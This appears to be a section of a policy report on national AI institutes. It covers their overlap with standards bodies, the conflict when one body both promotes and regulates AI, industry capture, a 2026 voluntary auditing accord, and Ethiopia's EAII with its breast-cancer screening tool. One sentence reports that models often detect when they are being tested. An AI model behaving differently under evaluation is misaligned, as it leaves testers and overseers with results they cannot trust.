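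Britain could see more duplication. In 2024 its AI Security Institute left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, but ministers now want the security institute to take a significant role too. In Japan, some of the institute's staff also serve as secretaries for the country's work on international standards committees. This can limit duplication because they know what both the institute and the committees are writing.

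Overlap with standards bodies therefore seems mostly harmless. Institutes have recent testing experience that general committees lack. The main drawback is that companies may have to repeat a test in a slightly different form.

### Promotion and regulation in one body

Combining promotion with regulation is more dangerous. A body that promotes AI gets credit when hospitals, courts and companies use more of it. If the same body must also ban unsafe systems, each ban counts against its other goal. Even an honest official may inspect a partner's product later than a stranger's, or give a popular project another six months to fix a fault.

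The standard example is the US Atomic Energy Commission. From 1954 it had to encourage a private nuclear power industry while also licensing the reactors and setting their safety rules. Critics argued that it was too lenient because it wanted the industry to grow. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

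The split removed the formal conflict but not all of its effects. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the new regulator. Many of its staff had come from the old commission, and changing agencies didn't necessarily change how they thought.

AI differs from nuclear power in ways that weaken the comparison. Reactors are few and take years to build, so a regulator has more time to examine each one than it has for an AI system. Governments also use AI themselves, in courts and tax offices, so a ministry can be promoter, customer and regulator at once. If anything, this makes the conflict harder to avoid.

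A small state can reply that it cannot staff both a research institute and a regulator. If it has twelve people who can test an advanced model and puts six in each body, each may have one specialist in cybersecurity and none in biology, and a single resignation could end a line of work. The argument is serious, since even South Korea has only six technical evaluators. Araujo and colleagues add that rules may be technically sounder when the experts work in the agency that writes them.

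But the argument only justifies sharing the testers. Someone else, such as a data protection authority or a court, can use the testers' report to decide whether to fine a company or withdraw a product. This might require a few lawyers rather than a second laboratory. The country could also publish the reports and bar the testers from judging any system they had built or sold. The same arrangement would suit the EAII if Ethiopia's AI bill made it an enforcer.

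In June the Commerce Department, which is supposed to help American AI win abroad, shut down two of the country's leading models within hours. That complicates the usual story that a promoter is too soft on industry. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, soon warned that restricting access would undercut the president's own strategy, and the department lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks. Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios. The company may have fixed the problem, but when one department both promotes and restricts AI, outsiders can't easily tell whether it lifted a restriction for safety reasons or commercial ones.

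### Are the safety institutes too narrow or redundant?

In 2024, Araujo and colleagues collected criticisms that the first safety institutes were too narrow, duplicated other bodies' work, and were too close to industry. Events in the two years since have supported some of these criticisms more than others.

The complaint about narrowness came from two opposing sides. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that safety tests can be gamed, cover bias and fairness poorly, and examine models outside the settings where people use them. Interest groups, especially in the United States, thought the focus on safety would slow innovation and help China.

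Araujo and colleagues replied that an institute can't do everything at once and should publish its priorities in order, with reasons. They would leave most of AI's wider effects to sector agencies.

Since then, the largest institutes have mostly moved towards the second group of critics. Britain ruled out a focus on bias, and the American centre took on the defence of American industry. Canada's and India's institutes still fund work on discrimination and on languages that English-speaking testers neglect, so the network as a whole has a broader focus than its best-funded members.

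The researchers' point about method has held up better than the argument over topics. Models now often detect when they are being tested, and the joint test of agents found many failures that a list of questions would have missed. Institutes have responded by building more realistic tests, which is slow and expensive. The political complaint is harder to judge because nobody has shown that voluntary testing by a small institute slowed a country's AI industry.

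Critics said the institutes duplicated the work of older international bodies and of each other. If ten countries test the same model for the same dangers, the tenth may learn very little. Araujo and colleagues suggested that the institutes specialise. Japan and the Netherlands could work on AI chips, Britain and Canada on research, and the EU and Brazil on rules. Small countries could share a regional institute. The critics also noted that all the institutes were then in high-income countries, but India and Kenya now have their own.

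Governments have instead specialised mainly by language, probably because this requires no agreement between them. South Korea, for example, has an obvious reason to test in Korean, whatever Britain does.

*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, discusses mutual recognition, under which institutes would accept each other's tests. A developer would then go through one evaluation instead of several. The joint pilot suggests that this would be premature, because three institutes got different reading scores from the same model. The institutes would first have to agree on how to prompt a model.

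The pilot also supports the best argument for redundancy, that a second test can expose an error in the first. Singapore corrected its maths score by more than six points after comparing results with the other teams, and might never have noticed the problem alone.

A country that relies on another's tests also runs a political risk. *Safer together* warns that depending heavily on a partner could do great harm if diplomatic tensions ended cooperation. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* predicted that a Trump presidency would weaken the institutes' joint work. This was partly right. The United States is still in the network, but in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute. Britain could at least resume testing as soon as access returned, because it had its own staff and tools. A government that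 had left testing to the Americans would have had to build both from nothing.

### Are they too close to industry?

Testing a model before release requires a good relationship with its developer. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. Some critics also worried that friendly voluntary testing would make governments less interested in passing laws.

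Araujo and colleagues argued that institutes should be open about their work, stay technical and leave regulation to others. They also recorded early signs that the institutes' closeness to companies had limits. In 2024 journalists reported that some companies had not given the British institute the access it wanted, but the institute denied this.

Only part of this answer has worked. The British institute publishes a good deal, and reports on dozens of vulnerabilities suggest that developers have not dissuaded it from looking for them. Openness was supposed to guard against capture, but the American centre has stopped publishing its assessments of particular models, without any change in the law.

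Secrecy also affects who has influence. Only a handful of companies took part when officials discussed the new framework for reviewing models, according to a source quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller laboratories were unhappy. A company left out of the discussions may have to guess at rules that its larger rivals helped to shape. Chatham House notes that lobbying reportedly shortened the government's review period.

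Closeness can also hurt a company. The June directive against Anthropic followed a warning from another American company, which may have been a competitor. Officials should take such warnings seriously, but a rival has a reason to exaggerate. An independent tester who could try to repeat the alleged attack would protect both the public and the accused company.

Voluntary testing may delay legislation, but it evidently doesn't prevent it. Britain has waited two years for the AI bill its government promised, and a working voluntary arrangement probably made the delay easier. Yet the same government is now seeking compulsory powers through a cybersecurity bill. The EU passed its AI Act while its officials were already working with the institutes.

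A newer arrangement brings testing even closer to the companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company is to set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, though its text allows that laws may follow.

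The AI labs have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Their dates for control standards and board reviews are in January, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled the standards they should audit against.

If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same weakness, and after the Enron scandal the United States created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. CAISSI could do something similar for AI by writing the minimum tests and repeating a sample of them itself. The overlap would then be useful, because a company's auditor would know that a government team might run the same test and get a different result. The centre would need a larger budget for this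 and would have to start publishing its results again.

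## What sets the Ethiopian model apart?

The EAII differs from the other institutes mainly in how many jobs it combines. It builds software for the state, drafts AI policy, develops standards and coordinates the agencies that use AI. Its formal line to the prime minister is also unusual. Its legal basis, its fees and its lack of a programme for testing frontier models are much less distinctive when it is compared with institutes outside Britain as well. The government's claim to have founded Africa's first AI institute is doubtful.

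### Five questions, one strong difference

| Question | EAII | Closest match elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What created it? | A cabinet regulation | Saudi Arabia's ICAIRE has a statute that the cabinet approved | Weak |
| Whom does it answer to? | The prime minister | The UAE's authority answers to the cabinet | Moderate |
| Which jobs does it have? | Research, products, policy, standards and coordination | The UAE's authority and Rwanda's new agency | Strong |
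| What can it compel? | No known powers over companies | Nearly all the other institutes | None |
| What money does it get? | State funding and fees, in unknown amounts | ICAIRE can also charge for services | Weak |

The regulation sets the EAII apart from the British institute, but not from all the others. South Korea's institute has its own article in an act of parliament, and Italy's is based on a law. Those laws are probably harder to change than a cabinet regulation.

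The EAII may be more distinctive in reporting directly to the prime minister, since most institutes belong to a ministry, agency or university. In France, an office of the prime minister leads INESIA jointly with the economy ministry. In Britain, the institute's chief technology officer was also advising the prime minister in early 2026, but that personal link could end when she changes jobs, whereas the EAII's formal link would remain under a new director.

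The EAII differs most clearly from other institutes in the range of jobs it does. Other governments do much the same work but spread it over several bodies, as South Korea does with safety, policy support and general research. Nigeria comes close if one counts the whole of NITDA, which has a research centre and can write regulations. The Emirati and Rwandan bodies, both approved in June 2026, combine coordination with some research or technical work. If they develop as planned, the EAII will seem less exceptional, as an early example of a model that several governments wanted.

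The EAII has no known programme for evaluating frontier models, unlike the British, American and South Korean institutes but like the Italian, Saudi and Nigerian ones. This is a reasonable choice for now, because Ethiopia has no frontier developer and foreign developers have little reason to give the EAII early access to their models.

### Products and fees

According to ENA, Abiy said in November 2025 that the EAII had built Mesob, a platform offering more than 100 services in one place, along with systems for the finance and revenue ministries and the customs commission. The institute was also working on drones and cloud computing. Its language tools are meant to let speakers of Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Afar communicate without an interpreter.

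The safety institutes build few AI products of this kind. Britain's Inspect and the main Japanese and Singaporean tools are software for testing AI models. But Egypt's government does build AI products. In August 2025 the communications ministry's Applied Innovation Center launched a breast-cancer detection system with the Baheya Foundation, according to TechAfrica News' *AI in Healthcare* (2025). The developers used more than 60,000 mammogram images, and the system was already helping doctors at Baheya's hospitals, according to CairoScene's *MENA's First AI Breast Cancer Detection System Launched in Egypt*.

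So building products doesn't make Ethiopia unique. Egypt separates the jobs only a little more than Ethiopia does. Its national AI council has no laboratory, but the communications minister who chairs the council also launched the cancer system.

Fees are not unique to the EAII either, but they matter more there than at ICAIRE because the EAII also develops standards. One likely source of income is its data centre, which serves government agencies and financial institutions, according to GSMA. This is fairly harmless, since a bank can check for itself whether the servers are running. A court would find it much harder to judge a transcription system, and might reasonably ask the national AI institute whether to buy one.

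### Was it "Africa's first"?

In February 2026 Abiy told the African Union summit that Ethiopia had established "Africa's first Artificial Intelligence Institute" in 2020, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Sets Sight on AI Leadership in Africa* (2026).

Whether Ethiopia was first depends on what counts as an institute. Ethiopia founded a research centre in 2020, which became an institute only in 2022. If research centres count, South Africa's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, a network of university groups with government funding, is older, dating from 2011. If only bodies called institutes count, Ethiopia's date should be 2022, and its being first would mean little more than that it used the name first.

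Ethiopia was among the first African countries to give AI its own government research body. Its centre opened about six months before Nigeria's, and Egypt's council, approved in 2019, doesn't do research.

### The breast-cancer tool, from builder to complaint

Breast cancer is the most common cancer among Ethiopian women, and more than 72% of cases are diagnosed at an advanced stage. Mammography, or breast X-ray imaging, is scarce outside Addis Ababa, so many women have to travel to the capital for it. In 2023, the EAII launched a tool that checks these images for signs of cancer. It is supposed to help radiologists focus on the scans that need a closer look.

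England began recruiting women for a trial of similar technology in November 2026. The trial, called EDITH, makes a useful comparison because different bodies handle the different steps:

| Step | EAII's tool | EDITH trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | The EAII | Developers outside Britain's AI institute |
| Who sets the standard? | Unclear | The National Health Service (NHS) |
| Who tests it? | The EAII, with hospitals and a private clinic | Two universities |
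| Who approves it for hospitals? | Probably health authorities | The device regulator and the NHS |
| Who hears a complaint? | Probably the hospital or a court | The NHS, then an independent ombudsman |

The EAII's own engineers and data scientists built the Ethiopian tool with advice from cancer doctors. By April 2025, when GSMA described the project, the institute had piloted the tool in four public health facilities, including St. Paul's Hospital in Addis Ababa, where medical professionals validated it. A private company, Pioneer Diagnostics, was helping with further tests. GSMA calls the pilot successful but doesn't report how many cancers the tool found or missed.

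The standard the tool had to meet is unclear. GSMA mentions "required clinical standards" without naming them. The 2024 policy makes the EAII responsible for developing AI standards, but a medical tool should also meet the health authorities' standards. As of April 2025, the health ministry had not directed doctors to use AI for diagnosis.

The tool has a patent, but a patent doesn't show that a tool is safe to use on patients. In July 2024 Ethiopia's intellectual property authority granted the institute patents for four tools, covering breast cancer, diabetic disease, children's skin diseases and coffee leaf disease, according to FBC's *Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute receives patent rights for its four innovative works* (2024).

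The Ethiopian Food and Drug Authority is responsible for safety. It has approved locally made newborn warmers and jaundice lamps, according to AHRI, a medical research institute in Addis Ababa. There is no public sign that the authority has approved the cancer tool. It may not have needed to during a pilot, but someone should make that decision before hospitals use the tool routinely.

Complaints are the least certain step. Suppose the tool marks a woman's scan as normal and she is later found to have cancer. If a radiologist had also read the scan, the decision wouldn't have been fully automated, so her right to human intervention under the data protection law probably wouldn't apply. She would have to complain to the hospital or go to court. She would have a stronger case if the tool had set her scan aside and nobody had looked at it. Unreviewed scans will become more common if the tool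 saves radiologists as much work as the EAII hopes.

England's EDITH trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Two experts now read each mammogram, and the trial tests whether AI can replace one of them, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The universities of Cambridge and Warwick lead the study. Xinhua reported that at least one radiologist will still read every image, and that the NHS will change its screening only if AI proves as safe and effective as the current method.

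The Royal College of Radiologists, a professional body for doctors, welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

The British standard may be too strict for Ethiopia. Without AI, two experts read a British woman's mammogram, while an Ethiopian woman may wait a long time for one expert to read hers, or never have a mammogram at all. A tool that is somewhat worse than two radiologists could still save lives in Ethiopia, but doctors would have to know how much worse it was, and in which cases.

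A single accuracy figure would not tell them. The Egyptian system is reportedly about 90% accurate. Suppose that a tool is right for 90% of women with cancer and 90% of women without it, and that it screens 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer. (In British screening, fewer than 1% of images show signs of cancer.) The tool finds 90 cancers and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy women. The share of flagged women who have cancer is

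90 ÷ (90 + 990) ≈ 8%.

A program that called every scan normal would be 99% accurate on the same women but would find no cancers. Hospitals therefore need to know separately what share of cancers a tool misses and what share of healthy women it flags.

### The case for keeping it together

Ethiopia has few AI specialists, and some of them leave. When GSMA launched its report, the EAII's head, Worku Gachena, acknowledged problems in getting data experts, infrastructure and standardised data policies, according to Ethiopanorama. If the government split the institute into a builder, a standards body and a coordinator, each might be too small to do its job well. Having projects in the same building also makes it easier for an engineer who has worked on court transcription to help with a tool for customs officers.

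Local languages are another reason to centralise the work. The EAII says it has used thousands of hours of recordings for its speech tools. Collecting recordings once and using them in courts, clinics and tax offices is much cheaper than having each ministry start again. This matters in Ethiopia because its ministries keep separate datasets and rarely share them systematically.

A single body also makes it clearer who is responsible. If the EAII misses a target, the prime minister knows whom to ask, whereas responsibility is harder to trace in a network like Canada's.

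The cancer tool complicates this last argument, however. Two years after its launch, the EAII was still waiting for the health ministry's full support. Some doctors at regional medical centres doubted that the tool was reliable, and many were too busy to learn a new system without help. The institute's direct access to the prime minister had not solved either problem, and it still needed hospitals to use the tool it had built.

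### The case against

The main concern is that the EAII can end up judging its own products. If it writes a standard for medical AI, its staff will already know what their own tool can do. They might in good faith consider the tool's weaknesses acceptable because they know how hard it was to do better. A private company with a rival product would then have to meet a standard that its competitor wrote.

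The institute also gets little outside scrutiny. Its partners mostly support its work. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, helped to draft recommendations that informed Ethiopia's AI policy. In July 2026 it agreed to expand its cooperation with the EAII, according to allAfrica's *Tony Blair Backs Ai-Driven Public Service Reform* (2026). Such a partner can give useful advice but is badly placed to publish a harsh assessment. In Britain, by contrast, a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in the system around the country's institute. Ethiopia's parliament doesn't seem to have published anything similar about the EAII.

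The case for pooling specialists is convincing for research and software development but much weaker for evaluation. To compare a tool's answers with patients' confirmed diagnoses, a hospital needs doctors, a statistician and permission to publish, but not a team of AI engineers. Ethiopia could therefore have another organisation test the EAII's medical products without splitting up the institute.

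### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank's advice to developing countries supports part of what the EAII does. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*, published in August 2026, the bank recommended that countries adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only over time advance towards building frontier AI. This order is meant to keep them from spending heavily on advanced AI before they have the electricity, internet access and skills to support it.

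The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says adopting AI is the best place to start, but adapting it should bring the largest benefits. The bank is particularly keen on "small AI", cheap tools that can work through text messages, voice calls or basic phones. It expects AI to help scarce professionals more than it replaces them. Generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, while AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2%.

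The World Bank's advice to adopt and adapt AI fits Ethiopia's circumstances. *World Bank Tells Ethiopia to Adopt and Adapt AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that AI would have a fairly small immediate effect on Ethiopian jobs and that the country had weak digital infrastructure and a shortage of skills. The government's own strategy, *Digital Ethiopia 2030* (Office of the Prime Minister of Ethiopia), puts internet penetration at 45%.

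The EAII's language tools are good examples of adapting. The cancer tool is harder to classify. The institute developed its own model with local data, rather than testing an existing product on Ethiopian mammograms and changing it only if it did badly. That may have been the right decision if foreign products were too expensive or less accurate for Ethiopian women, but nobody seems to have published a comparison. Neither approach would help a town without a mammography machine.

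The institute wants to go beyond adapting and become the continent's leading AI research and development centre by 2030, according to the Direction générale du Trésor. This long-term goal is a problem only if it draws engineers away from less glamorous work, such as making a tool run on an old computer in a regional clinic. That work could determine whether rural hospitals can use the tool at all, because sending large medical images to the EAII's data centre over slow or unreliable networks is impractical.

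The World Bank also warns against depending on a single supplier. It is mainly worried about the few companies that control the most advanced models, but a government that relies on its own institute can face a similar problem. If the EAII supplies the courts, police, customs and hospitals, a fault or budget cut at the institute could affect them all. Agencies could reduce the risk by keeping their data in formats that another supplier can use.

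### What nobody can check yet

The World Bank considers it harder to find out which AI pilots deliver results than to start them. The EAII has many pilots and products but no published independent evaluation of any of the main ones. A hospital could begin evaluating the cancer tool with old mammograms that the EAII's engineers have never seen, from women whose diagnosis doctors later confirmed. If the tool found 90 of 100 cancers, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, precise enough to show whether a larger trial is worthwhile. A similar check of the court transcription system could compare a sample of its transcripts with the recordings.

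The institute's finances are just as hard to judge. Its total budget matters less than how much of it comes from fees and which agencies pay them. Ethiopia's federal auditor general could examine this, along with whether the agencies considered other suppliers and still use what they bought. No such audit of the EAII appears to be public.

If fees bring the EAII only a little money, mostly from renting out servers, its conflict of interest is mild, and publishing its test results might be enough to deal with it. If the institute depends on selling AI to the agencies it coordinates, the government would have good reason to give the standards work to another body.
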